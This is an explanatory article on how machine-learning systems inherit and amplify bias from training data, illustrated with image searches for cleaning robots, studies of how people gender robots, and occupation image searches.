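# Bias inherited from training data in machine-learning systems, from image searches for cleaning robots to hiring tools

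## How a learned system takes on the bias of its examples

Inherited bias is a systematic skew in a machine-learning system's output that comes from a skew in the examples it learned from. A familiar case is an image search for a housecleaning robot that returns female-looking figures. A robot has no gender, only a perceived gender, which is the one that viewers or software assign to a pictured person or robot. Here it comes from the illustrators. AI Myths' *AI equals shiny humanoid robots* criticises, among other pictures, one of a robot with breasts serving a book on a silver platter, which Pelican Books used to promote a guide to AI.

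Pictures like that one, along with web pages and records of past hiring decisions, end up as training data, the examples from which a system learns. Many examples have a label, usually added by a person, which is the answer the system learns to predict. The label might be "woman, vacuuming" for a photograph or "hired" for a job application.

A learned system is a formula with many adjustable numbers. The training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the label, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the mismatch. It repeats this with more examples until the outputs stop getting much closer to the labels. Language models are trained the same way on text, with the next word as the label. Vision-language models are also trained this way, on pictures together with text, and can then match images, describe them or answer questions about them.

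The measure of mismatch depends only on the output and the label, not on how the label came about. A photograph may be labeled "woman" because it shows a woman or because an annotator assumed that anyone holding a mop must be one, and the correction to the system's numbers is the same. Testing often misses the problem too, because developers usually test the system on a held-back part of the same data, where reproducing the annotator's assumption counts as correct.

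### Missing people and an unequal record

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) argues that "biased data", often given as the whole explanation for these failures, covers too many different faults to help anyone fix them. Bias enters the systems described below in four main ways. The sample can leave people out, the world it records can be unequal, the labels can err in one direction, and a variable correlated with gender can stand in for it after gender is deleted from the data.

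Each training example makes a small correction to a system's numbers, so a group with few examples has little influence on them, and the system ends up fitting other groups better. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, took about 45% of its pictures from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag report that a classifier trained on it was worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India than in pictures from North America and Western Europe. A representative sample doesn't fully solve this, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will still have rather few examples in it. Test sets can also underrepresent a group. Commercial face-analysis software did drastically worse on dark-skinned women, but they made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the faces in two common test sets, so the failure barely lowered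 the software's scores.

Now suppose that nobody is missing and every label is right. If women do most of the cleaning in some country, then an honest collection of photographs of cleaning will mostly show women, and a system that learns from it will associate the two. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, and they treat it as a concern about the state of the world, which no improvement in sampling or measurement removes. Whether it even counts as a skew depends on the baseline, meaning the standard against which one measures: equal shares, labour statistics or the training data itself. (Image searches for occupations are where people have argued most about which to use.)

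### When the labels err in one direction

The labels in training data are often wrong, and often more so for some groups than for others. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives the example of medical diagnoses, which are often less accurate for women and people on low incomes. A system trained on those diagnoses therefore learns from worse labels for these groups. Uneven monitoring can also distort labels. If a factory monitors one group of workers more strictly, it will record more mistakes by that group even if its members make no more mistakes than other workers.

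An invented example shows why the direction of labelling errors matters more than their number. An employer has 1,000 old job applications, 500 from women and 500 from men, and half of each group is truly qualified. A manager has labelled every application "qualified" or "unqualified" and got 100 of them (10%) wrong. In this example, the system can tell from an application whether the applicant is qualified and whether the applicant is a woman. For each combination, such as qualified women, it learns the share that the manager labelled "qualified".

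| Applicants | Labelled "qualified" if the 100 errors fall at random | Labelled "qualified" if all 100 fall on qualified women |
|---|---|---|
| 250 qualified women | 90% | 60% |
| 250 qualified men | 90% | 100% |
| 250 unqualified women | 10% | 0% |
| 250 unqualified men | 10% | 0% |

If the manager's 100 errors are random, the manager wrongly rejects 25 of the 250 qualified women and 25 of the 250 qualified men, and wrongly passes 25 unqualified people in each group. The scores move toward the middle by the same amount for everyone. The 500 qualified people tie for the highest score, so if the employer has 250 interviews to offer, about half go to women. If all 100 errors are instead rejections of qualified women, qualified men score 1.0, qualified women score 0.6, and all 250 interviews go to men.

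Experiments show that a learned system can tolerate many labelling errors if they are random. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, took a standard set of handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. Their network still recognised more than 90% of new digits. The corrections from random labels roughly cancel, which leaves the small, consistent push from the correct ones. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that when errors are evenly scattered, certain networks given unlimited data still reach the best possible classifier as long as the error rate stays below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of possible answers. With two possible answers, the limit is one half.

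Rolnick and colleagues also found that networks cope with errors that lean toward particular wrong answers, provided the correct label stays the most common one by a small margin. Since 60% of the qualified women have the right label, a system that gives only a yes or no would accept them. But if the employer ranks people by score, their 0.6 puts them below anyone who scores 1.0. Had only 180 of the women been qualified, the same 100 errors would have left 80 correct labels out of 180, or 44%, and even a yes-or-no system would have turned down every qualified woman.

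Random errors cancel only given enough data, which small groups may not have. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) reports a test of training methods designed to withstand label errors, on data in which a minority made up 30%. Calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match real frequencies, held up for the majority until roughly a quarter of the labels were wrong, but worsened for the minority even at low error rates.

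### Gender after someone deletes gender

The obvious fix in the hiring case is to remove gender from the applications. If nothing else in them revealed it, this would partly work. Of the 500 qualified applicants, 400 have the right label, so each of the 500 would score 0.8, and the manager's errors would affect women and men equally.

Real applications are full of proxies, features that stand in for others, as a women's college on a résumé stands in for gender. Among the qualified applications, those that name a women's college carry the label "qualified" 60% of the time, well below the rest. A system fits these labels better if it takes account of the college, so training will lead it to do so even if no one has mentioned gender. *Transitioning from Real to Synthetic data* (2021) cites earlier research that found information about race, gender and age in a model's internal representations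 even though the developers had kept those attributes out of training. A proxy can be as diffuse as a dialect. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes language models that make racist associations from a speaker's dialect alone.

Labels can also be proxies, as when developers use arrest records to predict crime or colleges use grade averages to predict success. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, the same amount of crime produces more arrests there, so even a system that predicts arrests very well will consistently overestimate that neighbourhood's crime relative to the other's.

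### From two thirds to all

A learned system sometimes enlarges the skew in its training data. Suppose a system learns from 100 pictures of people vacuuming, 67 of women and 33 of men, and must then label new pictures in which the person is a blur and the only clue is the vacuum cleaner. It could match the proportions in its examples, labeling 67% of the new pictures "woman" and the rest "man". But if it gives the most likely answer each time, it will label every picture "woman".

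The jump from 67% to 100% is bias amplification, which means the output is more skewed than the training data. A formal measure of it came from work on labelling photographs of housework. Bias amplification can happen without any mistake by the developers. If the new pictures also divide 67 to 33, always answering "woman" is right 67% of the time. Randomly answering "woman" 67% of the time and "man" 33% of the time is right in only about 56% of cases (0.67 × 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.33). A developer who cares only about accuracy will therefore choose the system that never answers "man".

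Taori and Hashimoto (2022) make the same point in *Data Feedback Loops* with pictures of women in healthcare. Two thirds of the women are nurses and one third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures distinguishes them, so the most accurate possible classifier labels them all as nurses. When a picture does show which job a woman has, the system does not need to fall back on the majority label. The effect also depends on the type of system. Some image classifiers that always give their top answer still assign labels in close to the original proportions, apparently because they fit their training examples so exactly that the minority cases affect their output.

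### Outputs that come back as training data

A system's skewed outputs can also end up in later training data. Taori and Hashimoto analyse a case in which people use software to tag their photographs, then post them online. The developer later collects those photographs to train the next version, so the earlier version's errors become training labels.

They ran this loop on photographs of everyday activities, starting with 20,000 pictures and adding 5,000 per round, of which the current model had labelled 4,000 and people 1,000. In the activities where women predominated, women made up 70% of the labels. The first model predicted "woman" 90% of the time, and after 16 rounds the figure was 97%. Of that 27-point increase over the labels, 20 points came from the first training run, before there had been any feedback. When people labelled half the new pictures, the figure still reached 95%. In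 activities where men predominated, the predictions became more male.

The skew added by the first training run limits how far the loop can amplify bias. Let δ be the skew that one training run adds, m the number of new examples per round that people label, and k the number that the model labels. Taori and Hashimoto prove that, if later training runs add no more skew than the first, the total amplification never exceeds δ × (m + k)/m, however long the loop runs. When the model supplies four fifths of the new labels, the multiplier is 5. In the photographs of activities, δ was 20 points, so the limit was 100 points, which rules nothing out. In a second experiment, half of the pictures showed dogs, and the classifier at first reproduced that share almost exactly, so δ was close to zero. After 90 rounds, the share of "dog" answers had risen by less than one percentage point.

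So a loop can be nearly harmless if the model reproduces the proportions in its training data and people keep supplying fresh labels. Human text, at least, is becoming a smaller share of the web, which is the largest source of text for language models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had generated or edited, and that the share had lately been growing by some 8 percentage points a year. How much of this text a developer collects depends on which sites they use, since the share ranges from about 12% on the most heavily linked sites to 27% on the least linked. These figures count pages and don't measure how skewed the text on them is.

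A language model can become more biased when it is trained on its own text. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model on 27,752 professional biographies written by people, and then for five rounds on biographies the model had written. After each round, they tested how accurately it identified the professions of real women and real men, and combined the differences into a gap score, where higher is worse. The score rose from 13.18 to 19.38 when each artificial biography started from the opening words of a real one. Over the same rounds, the model got steadily better at predicting the text it was learning from, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have seen improvement.

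When the biographies were instead generated from a prompt with three real ones as samples, the gap score rose to 18.82 in the second round and then fell to 13.45. By then the model's accuracy at the task had dropped from 80% to 72%, so the smaller gap may owe more to general decline than to any gain in fairness. Two further runs, which trained a fresh copy of the model each round, ended at 17.92 and 18.90. The gap therefore rose clearly in three settings out of four, all using one dataset and one very small model. These results make the worry reasonable, but they don't show what happens in a large model whose developers filter their data and mix in plenty of human text. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, study the same general process, in which the outputs of earlier models pollute the training sets of later ones, and also conclude that it amplifies bias.

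Some feedback loops involve users' behaviour. A recommender system decides what its users see, and their reactions become its next batch of training data. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) explains that even small distortions compound in this way. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which sorts feedback loops into five types, gives the example of a speech recogniser that only native speakers end up using, so that all its new data come from them. The skew is hard to detect from the system's own data because the people whose recordings could have revealed it no longer supply any.

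### Two kinds of harm

Researchers distinguish between the representational and allocative harm that such a system can do. Representational harm is depicting a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, or leaving it out. Allocative harm is withholding a job, a loan or another good from members of a group. The same output can do both. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a search engine that disproportionately shows advertisements about criminal records when someone searches for an African American name. The advertisements do representational harm by reinforcing a stereotype, whatever happens next. If a lender sees them and denies the person named a loan, the harm is also allocative.

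Allocative harm is easier to count. *How AI Fails Women* (2026), an advocacy report from the Gender Equity Policy Institute, describes a large American lender whose pricing model rated women as riskier borrowers than their repayments justified. That harm can be measured in dollars, with repayment records as a baseline. The housecleaning robot example has no dollar figure or baseline, which may be part of why people disagree about how much it matters.

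### Where a remedy can act

Mitigation is any change to a system's data, training, output or use that is intended to reduce bias. Which of these changes will help depends on how the bias entered the system.

Collecting more data corrects some biases but not others, as Suresh and Guttag show with two imaginary colleagues. One has built a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. The other has a system that learned from human ratings of job candidates and seldom rates women as suitable. He collects more ratings of women too, but nothing changes, because the ratings themselves were biased. The employer with 1,000 applications has the same problem. Another 10,000 labels from the same manager would only make the figure of 0.6 more precise, whereas a second, fairer reading of the old applications might correct it. Removing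 bad data is also risky. Birhane notes that filters meant to remove toxic text from training data also remove a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities, including the language in which LGBTQI+ communities discuss sexual health.

A developer can instead alter the training, usually by adding a constraint, such as requiring the system to recognise qualified people at the same rate in both groups. This works only as well as the labels that define "qualified". Wang and colleagues construct a case in which group A's labels are all correct and a quarter of group B's are wrong. A classifier under an equal-rates constraint finds half of the people labelled qualified in each group, but it finds half of those who are actually qualified in group A and two thirds in group B. Without the constraint, a separate classifier for each group would have labelled everyone correctly. The researchers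 conclude that imposing fairness on biased data without care can do at least as much harm as good.

Adjusting the output changes how people use the trained system's scores without changing the system itself. In the hiring example, a cut-off of 0.6 for women and 1.0 for men would let through exactly the qualified people. But setting those cut-offs requires knowing that the manager marked women down, and by how much. The law may also forbid taking gender into account in hiring at all, as Suresh and Guttag point out. An easy way to make outputs equal is to make them worse for whichever group was doing better, and Birhane writes that fairness measures often succeed this way.

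Correcting the training data can't prevent a system from being used for the wrong purpose. Courts have used tools built to estimate the risk of a future crime to help set the length of sentences, which nobody had designed them to do. An institution can restrict what a system may decide, keep it out of some decisions, or require an audit, in which an outsider feeds the system controlled inputs and measures its outputs. The auditor doesn't need the training data. Sending the hiring system pairs of applications that differ only in the name of the college would reveal the gap between 0.6 and 1.0, but not whether the manager's labels or some other fault had caused it.

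## Image searches for cleaning robots and other robots

Nobody seems to have published an audit of the query "housecleaning robot" or any close variant, so the claim that such a search returns female-looking figures is an observation, not a measured result. The closest published support is a remark in *Giving Robots a Voice* (van Rijn, Mertes and colleagues, 2024), a study of which voices suit which robots. The paper gives the often feminine look of cleaning robots in images as an example of a bias that a set of pictures can contain, but it includes no count.

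An audit would cost little. Someone would send the query from many fresh browsers to several search engines, have people code the figures in the top results, and repeat this with "warehouse robot" or just "robot" for comparison. Until then, the evidence comes from related searches, news pictures and catalogues of robots. That evidence makes the observation believable and helps show where the feminine figures would come from.

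### From the designer to the results page

Designers decide what the robots in photographs look like, while illustrators can draw robots without caring whether they could work. Designers can have commercial reasons to use stereotypes. Andra Keay, who heads the trade association Silicon Valley Robotics, argues in Robohub's *Should robots be gendered?* (2020) that companies are under financial pressure to exploit people's habit of treating machines as characters with a gender.

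Most cleaning robots that people own are flat, disc-shaped vacuums, with no face or body that could look feminine. Humanoid housekeeping robots are still mostly demonstrations or drawings, and Robohub reported in October 2026 that no robot system could yet reliably do laundry from start to finish. A page of image results full of humanoid cleaners would therefore mainly show what illustrators and marketing departments have imagined.

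The publisher then adds text to the picture, such as a caption and a headline. Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2021) point out in *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* that image search often relies on this text and not on the picture itself. A manufacturer probably captions a picture of a disc-shaped robot with its model name or "robot vacuum". An illustrator who wants to sell a drawing to many magazines has more reason to use a general caption, like "housecleaning robot". If captions do follow this pattern, which would be easy to check, the query matches the drawing better than it matches the robot vacuum people actually own.

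The search engine copies pictures and their text into an index, then searches it for entries that match the query. A program that compares only words can't distinguish a picture of a feminine android from one of a disc-shaped robot, so it returns whatever mix of pictures has captions that match the query.

Ranking decides which matching pictures come first. Makhortykh and colleagues explain that most engines favour websites with many backlinks (links from other sites) and sites they treat as authoritative, such as those of mainstream media and research institutions. Yandex, the Russian engine, puts more weight on how users behave. When developers train a ranking program on past clicks, the clicks serve as labels, so if people click on a striking android more often than on a disc-shaped cleaning robot, even out of amusement, the program learns to rank androids higher.

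When the skew in image results comes from training data, it is inherited bias in the strict sense. Text matching can produce the same results without having learned anything about robots. Some systems combine text matching with a vision-language model that compares the query with the picture itself. Such a model can inherit illustrators' habits from the captioned pictures in its training data.

Image search results can also affect what people publish. Makhortykh and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which teachers and journalists reuse the top-ranked pictures. Each reuse puts the picture on another page, with new text and perhaps new links, which can make it easier to find even if nobody retrains the ranking program.

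### What researchers have counted

On 27 February 2020, Makhortykh and colleagues used 200 automated browsers on machines in Frankfurt to search for images of "artificial intelligence". They divided the browsers among Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo, Yandex and the Chinese engine Baidu. Search engines shuffle their results to test different orders, so one browser's results can mislead. The researchers pooled the top 30 results from the 178 browsers that finished and removed duplicates. Two people then recorded whether each image showed anything human-like and, if so, its apparent race and sex.

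Human-like pictures, which included drawings of brains, made up more than 90% of the results on most engines. When the coders could assign a race, it was almost always white, and non-white figures appeared only on Baidu and Yandex. The skew by gender was weaker, and most figures had no recognisable sex. On the Western engines, female figures appeared mainly below the top ten and rarely exceeded 10% of the results, while male figures were almost absent. Results on Baidu and Yandex skewed male, partly because they included male developers and users.

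Both findings depend on how the coders interpreted the pictures. They counted an android made of white material as white, but a Scientific American article on a March 2026 study of robots' appearance notes that researchers often disagree about whether people see robots as having a race. The coders agreed least often about sex. The samples were also small, with 10 to 16 distinct pictures for each block of ten results, so one picture could change a share by 6 to 10 percentage points. The query did not include a job, so the search could not reveal a link between gender and housework.

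For *Giving AI a Body*, Ferrer, Balbuena and colleagues used Google searches in seven Latin American countries to collect 404 Spanish and Portuguese news articles about social robots, which are built to interact with people. They coded the articles, which covered two decades, with the help of a language model and had people validate the results. In *Si los robots no tienen género, ¿por qué siguen reproduciendo estereotipos?* (2026), Iliana Ferrer reports that the articles' pictures showed many more masculine robots than feminine ones, but the feminine ones appeared more often in homes.

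Ferrer also found that masculine and feminine robots were drawn or built differently. Most masculine robots had a recognisably human shape, perhaps with a muscular torso, but were not made to pass for a person. Feminine robots tended to be extremely realistic, with skin, hair, make-up and exaggerated hips or breasts. Feminine robots may therefore be the ones a reader remembers, even when they are in a minority.

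Catalogues of robots allow a comparison that doesn't depend on the press. For *The shape of our bias* (2022), Perugia, Guidi and colleagues asked 153 people to rate the masculinity, femininity and gender neutrality of the 251 robots in ABOT, a database of human-like robots. They released the ratings as the *ROBO-GAP dataset* (2022), in which every robot has scores from at least 25 people. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Hipólito, Winkle and Lie, 2023) reports totals of 115 neutral robots (46%), 98 masculine (39%) and 38 feminine (15%). Legs and torsos made a robot look masculine, while eyelashes and clothing made it look feminine. An illustrator who adds an apron to suggest housework may therefore also make the robot look feminine.

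All the raters were Italian, and viewers elsewhere might see the same robots differently, so any percentage of "feminine robots" depends partly on who rated them. Keay has found that Americans tend to see Pepper, a childlike humanoid, as a female helper, while people in Asia are more likely to see a boy. In *What Pronouns for Pepper?*, Seaborn and Frank (2022) reviewed 75 studies of the robot and found that researchers and participants gendered it inconsistently.

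*Analysis of Gender Stereotypes for the Design of Service Robots* (Costa, 2021) examined robots closer to those used for housework. The study coded 67 pictures of humanoid robots from the Chinese sales site Alibaba and identified gender norms in their design. However, it was about catering, and greeting restaurant customers is a different job from cleaning.

Keay made her own informal count of results for "woman building robot", a query in which "woman" is supposed to mean a person. In VentureBeat's *A call for increased visual representation and diversity in robotics* (2021), she reports that most of the results showed female robots. Searches for "man building robot" did not have the corresponding problem. According to Women in Robotics (2021), the network Keay founded, the count covered the top 400 results, with some variation in the search words.

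Part of the cause is surely a shortage of photographs of women, since Keay puts them at about 5% of the robotics industry in most places. But that doesn't explain why female robots appear in their place. Keay's remarks on language in the Robohub article suggest a reason. People tend to specify gender only when it is feminine, as in "female doctor". If they caption a feminine android "female robot" and a masculine one just "robot", then a search that includes "woman" will return feminine androids, while one that includes "man" will return few masculine ones.

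### Mostly masculine in general, mostly feminine at home

These counts fit the example they are meant to support if cleaning robots are a small and unusual part of the whole. Otherwise, with only 15% of human-like robots looking feminine, a search for cleaning robots ought to return few feminine figures. The table below uses invented numbers for 1,000 pictures, chosen so that the bottom row has the same percentages as ROBO-GAP.

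| Invented pictures of robots | Feminine | Masculine | Neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing housework | 60 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Doing anything else | 90 | 380 | 430 | 900 |
| All | 150 | 390 | 460 | 1,000 |

A picture drawn at random has a 150/1,000, or 15%, probability of showing a feminine robot. If the robot is doing housework, the probability is 60/100, or 60%. A search for "robot" draws on the bottom row and a search for "housecleaning robot" on the top one, so both impressions are correct.

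Ferrer's finding is about how often feminine-looking robots appear in homes. In the table, 60 of 150 feminine robots (40%) do, compared with 10 of 390 masculine ones (2.6%). The cleaning-robot example is about how often robots in homes look feminine, which is easy to confuse with the first proportion. Ferrer's finding could be true even if most robots in homes looked masculine. If 20% of the 150 feminine robots and 10% of the 390 masculine ones appeared in homes, feminine robots would be twice as likely to appear there, but masculine ones would still outnumber them by 39 to 30.

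Bayes' rule gives the point at which the balance tips. Write F for a feminine robot, M for a masculine one and H for a home:

P(F | H) / P(M | H) = [P(H | F) / P(H | M)] × [P(F) / P(M)]

ROBO-GAP has 38 feminine robots and 98 masculine ones. If news pictures had the same proportions, feminine robots would have to be more than about 2.6 times as likely as masculine ones to appear in homes in order to outnumber them there. Ferrer reports that feminine robots were more likely to appear in homes, but not by how much. The news study therefore supports a link between femininity and the home, but doesn't establish that the typical robot in a home looks feminine.

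The table also fits Keay's 2020 observation that the default style of robot was moving from male to female as the service-robot industry grew. With the invented numbers, if pictures of housework rose from 100 to 500 and nothing else changed, the feminine share of all pictures would rise from 15% to about 28% without any designer changing a robot.

Another possible explanation is that the housework itself makes viewers see a woman. Someone shown a plain grey android with a mop might call it feminine because of the mop. An audit could test this by having one group rate the original pictures and another rate the same robots with the mop and kitchen removed. Van Rijn and colleagues did something similar for a different purpose, placing all 175 of their robots on a white background to avoid cues from the setting. If the feminine share fell sharply in the edited pictures, the coders' own associations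 would account for much of the skew, but if it stayed at 60%, much of the skew would come from the designers and illustrators.

### How much the ranking adds

The 2020 audit compared results 1–10 with lower ones on the same engine, which gives a rough indication of the effect of ranking. Most of the Western engines put gender-neutral pictures in the top ten and more gendered ones further down, while Bing and Yandex did the opposite. Since most users look only at the top results, the order alone can determine whether they see a gendered machine.

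Makhortykh and colleagues suspect that the Western engines had done more to counter gender bias than racial bias. They also think government and university websites, which tend to rank highly, are unlikely to host sexualised pictures of AI. Outsiders would find it hard to separate these two explanations, and the researchers say their results are not enough to show that the search mechanisms themselves are biased.

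Much of the skew must arise earlier. Ferrer points out that people had designed the robots' bodies before any journalist photographed them, and that the study can't show who made those choices or why. Journalists added something of their own, since in three of every four articles the headline reinforced the meaning that the picture suggested. (Ferrer's sample had itself passed through Google's ranking, so it may differ from what newspapers printed.)

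None of the 251 robots in the ROBO-GAP catalogue came out as androgynous, meaning both masculine and feminine. The cause is unclear, even though the catalogue involves no press or search engine. TU Eindhoven's *How feminist do robots need to be?* (2022) suggests that designers may build only male, female or neutral robots, or that viewers may be unable to see both genders in one machine.

Measuring how much each stage contributes to the bias would require counting the feminine-looking robots among those on sale, in published pictures, in indexed pictures that match the query, and on the first page of results. If 30% of the matching pictures looked feminine and 60% of the first page did, the ranking would have added 30 percentage points, which would be bias amplification relative to the index. Outsiders can't inspect a search engine's index, but they could approximate it by checking several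 hundred results instead of twenty.

Illustrators and captions probably contribute most to the skew toward feminine pictures in image searches for cleaning robots, because a ranking program can promote such a picture only if someone has made it and the right words appear beside it. Training the program on clicks could then enlarge the skew considerably, and nobody outside the search companies has the data to rule that out.

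### A baseline for machines without gender

All of these calculations need a baseline for what counts as unskewed. Makhortykh and colleagues say they had no clear baseline for pictures of AI. They treated unequal access as the sign of bias, so a search would count as skewed if it made figures of one sex easier to find than the other, which amounts to a baseline of equal shares.

Suppose that 30% of the figures in an image search for cleaning robots looked feminine. Feminine figures would be too rare if the benchmark were equal shares, but twice as common as they should be if it were the ROBO-GAP catalogue, where 15% of robots are feminine. The ROBO-GAP comparison also depends on whether neutral robots are counted, because feminine robots make up 28% (38 of 136) of those that raters saw as having a gender. If the benchmark were the disc-shaped cleaning robots in people's homes, the search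 should show no gendered figures.

Labour statistics would be a poor benchmark for these search results. They record who does paid cleaning, and a robot need not resemble the people whose work it takes over. Matching the share of feminine-looking robots to the share of women among human cleaners would turn the present division of labour into a rule for how robots should look.

Comparing two searches avoids having to decide what share of the robots should look feminine. If 60% of the gendered figures looked feminine for "housecleaning robot" and 10% did for "security robot", the difference of 50 points would measure how strongly the pictures tie gender to the task, which is what people object to in the example. The comparison also cancels some of the raters' habits, because a rater who tends to see robots as feminine will do so in both searches. It can't cancel a tendency to see a robot as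 feminine only when there is a mop in the picture, so the cropped versions would still be needed.

### Whether people judge robots by gender

The evidence is mixed on whether customers want feminine cleaning robots, as a manufacturer might claim in defense of making one. In *Robot's Gendering Trouble*, Perugia and Lisy (2022) reviewed 35 papers and found that a robot's perceived gender did not affect how much people liked or accepted it, but strongly affected stereotyping. Hipólito and colleagues describe an example, a 2012 experiment by Eyssel and Hegel with two versions of one robot. People thought the short-haired version was better suited to transporting goods and monitoring equipment, and the long-haired one to preparing meals and caring for the elderly.

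Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology expected similar results, but found that a robot's gender made no significant difference to how well people thought it would do various jobs. Georgia Tech's *People Think Robots Are Pretty Incompetent and Not Funny, New Study Says* describes two studies in which a total of 200 people watched videos of humanoid robots introducing themselves, some as "James" in a male voice and some as "Mary" in a female one. According to Hipólito and colleagues, gender made no significant difference even for jobs with strong gender associations, such as nanny and firefighter. Participants slightly preferred a male robot for delivering packages, but the difference was too small to count as a finding.

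When a robot only said "Hi" in a neutral voice, most participants still assigned it a gender, and "male" was the most common answer. So people can readily assign a gender to a machine without letting that gender affect how they rate its competence.

The null result does not rule out gender bias. Participants had a low opinion of the robots' ability to do almost everything, including surgery, and Ayanna Howard, who led the research, wondered whether this had overridden any gender bias. The sample may also have been too small to reveal an effect. A comparison of two groups of 50 people (an assumed split) would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.56 standard deviations, and would often miss smaller ones. The jobs that Georgia Tech lists do not include cleaning.

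In a later experiment, *The Influence of Gendered Physical Attributes and Personality Traits on Robot Perception*, Grassini, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026) did ask about housework. They showed 329 people either a masculine or a feminine robot, using an image generator to make the two alike in apparent age and human likeness. People thought the masculine robot was better suited to masculine tasks, such as repairing a bike or guarding a home. The robot's appearance had no effect for feminine tasks, which included household upkeep and preparing meals.

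This study was larger, designed to have roughly a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.37 standard deviations between the robots. However, it used only one picture for each gender, and it averaged housework with four other tasks, including therapy and child care. Still, two studies have now tested for a penalty on masculine-looking robots in feminine jobs and found none, which weakens the commercial case for making housekeeping robots look feminine.

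Both studies measured what people think of robots. The representational harm would lie in how the pictures affect what people think of women, so neither study shows that the pictures are harmless. Schiebinger (2019), a historian of science, warns that designing robots to fit present stereotypes may amplify them. There is little direct evidence for such an effect. Hipólito and colleagues report one hint of it from Swedish schools, where pupils watched a video of a female-presenting robot answering a sexist insult with an argument. Boys who saw the video were afterwards less likely to agree that girls find computer science harder than boys do. Adults in a follow-up study showed no such change.

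### Changing the robots, the pictures and the search

Designers can remove gender cues, which is easiest if the robot does not look human. Keay's example is Relay, a hotel delivery robot that is a box on wheels. Its maker, Savioke, gave it a gender-neutral name and had it beep instead of speaking. In ROBO-GAP, robots also looked more neutral the less humanlike they were. A housekeeping robot with arms, a face and a voice will be much harder to make neutral.

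Removing gender cues may also just lead people to a different default. The Georgia Tech participants tended to hear a neutral voice as male. Keay argues that people also usually take a neutral-looking robot to be male unless it has explicit female features. Pepper's manufacturer calls it gender-neutral, yet viewers see a boy or a female helper. Designers would have to test each robot with its likely users rather than assume that a plain one will seem neutral.

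Alternatively, the maker could deliberately break the stereotype by giving the cleaning robot a masculine look. If appearance has no effect on how suitable a robot seems for housework, as Grassini and colleagues found, the maker would lose little by doing so. Hipólito and colleagues cite an experiment in which students were more willing to go on learning with a robot whose apparent gender did not match the stereotype for the subject. Howard would leave the choice to users and advises developers not to force a gender on the robot. Users can easily change a name or a voice, but a body is hard to alter after the robot leaves the factory.

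None of these designs would remove the pictures already online. Editors can act faster, since they choose an illustration for every article. AI Myths asks them to stop using feminised robots to illustrate AI. In 2021, Women in Robotics tried to supply better pictures by asking people to photograph women actively building or programming real robots and upload the results to Wikimedia Commons under a free licence. It aimed to get more than three such pictures into the top 100 results for "woman building robot", which suggests that few appeared there at the time.

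The same approach would suit cleaning robots. People could publish free, well-lit photographs of the machines that actually clean floors. The captions would have to include the general words that people search for, because a picture labelled only with a model number will not match "housecleaning robot". Better captions could also improve image generators, which developers train on captioned pictures. But a well-captioned photograph on a page with few backlinks may still appear far below an old drawing on a newspaper's website.

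Search companies can change the order of results directly. To correct the racial skew, Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that search engines either analyse the images as well as the text, or draw on a wider range of websites. Researchers have developed re-ranking methods for searches about human jobs, but robots lack the baseline these methods need. A program that balances masculine and feminine figures must first assign each robot a gender, and researchers across 75 studies of Pepper did not agree on its gender. The program would also fill the page with equal numbers of masculine and feminine androids, when the user may only have wanted to see a vacuum cleaner. Ranking pictures of working machines above imaginary ones would avoid both problems, at least while household cleaning robots have no faces.

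## Image searches for occupations

Researchers can compare pictures of human workers, but not of robots, with official figures on who does each job. They have done this with Google's image results since 2013. In three large comparisons, women made up a smaller share of the pictures than of the workforce. The gap averaged about 3 to 7 percentage points but was much wider for some jobs, including chief executive.

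### Counting the people in the pictures

For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson in July 2013 downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of 96 jobs listed in US labour statistics. Three online workers labelled the people in each picture, and the researchers used the majority label. They then dropped any job whose workers were hard to count, which left 45 jobs. "Dishwasher" mostly returned machines, "hairdresser" returned pictures of hairdressers with their clients, and many of the firefighters were dark silhouettes that some labellers called male anyway.

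The best-known example is "CEO". *Who's a CEO?* (Langston 2015) reports that women made up 11% of the people in the search results, compared with 27% of American chief executives. To measure the pattern across occupations, Kay and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the share of women in the pictures from their share in the job. For a job with equal numbers of women and men, the curve predicts 0.77 women for every man in the pictures. That is 43.5% women (0.77/1.77), which Kay and colleagues round to "about 45%", with a 95% confidence interval from 38.9% to 48.2%.

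Image search results may also exaggerate stereotypes, showing more than 75% men for a job that is 75% men, and likewise for women. Kay and colleagues found that an S-shaped curve that included this exaggeration fitted their data better than a curve without it, but the evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.06 in a formal comparison of the two curves). The exaggeration adds to the general shortage of women in results for jobs dominated by men and roughly cancels it for jobs dominated by women.

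Kay and colleagues also found that many of the women in the construction pictures were sexualised caricatures who almost certainly didn't work in construction. They called this the "sexy construction worker problem". Across all the jobs, raters thought people of their job's majority gender looked slightly more professional, although the raters' own expectations may have contributed to this.

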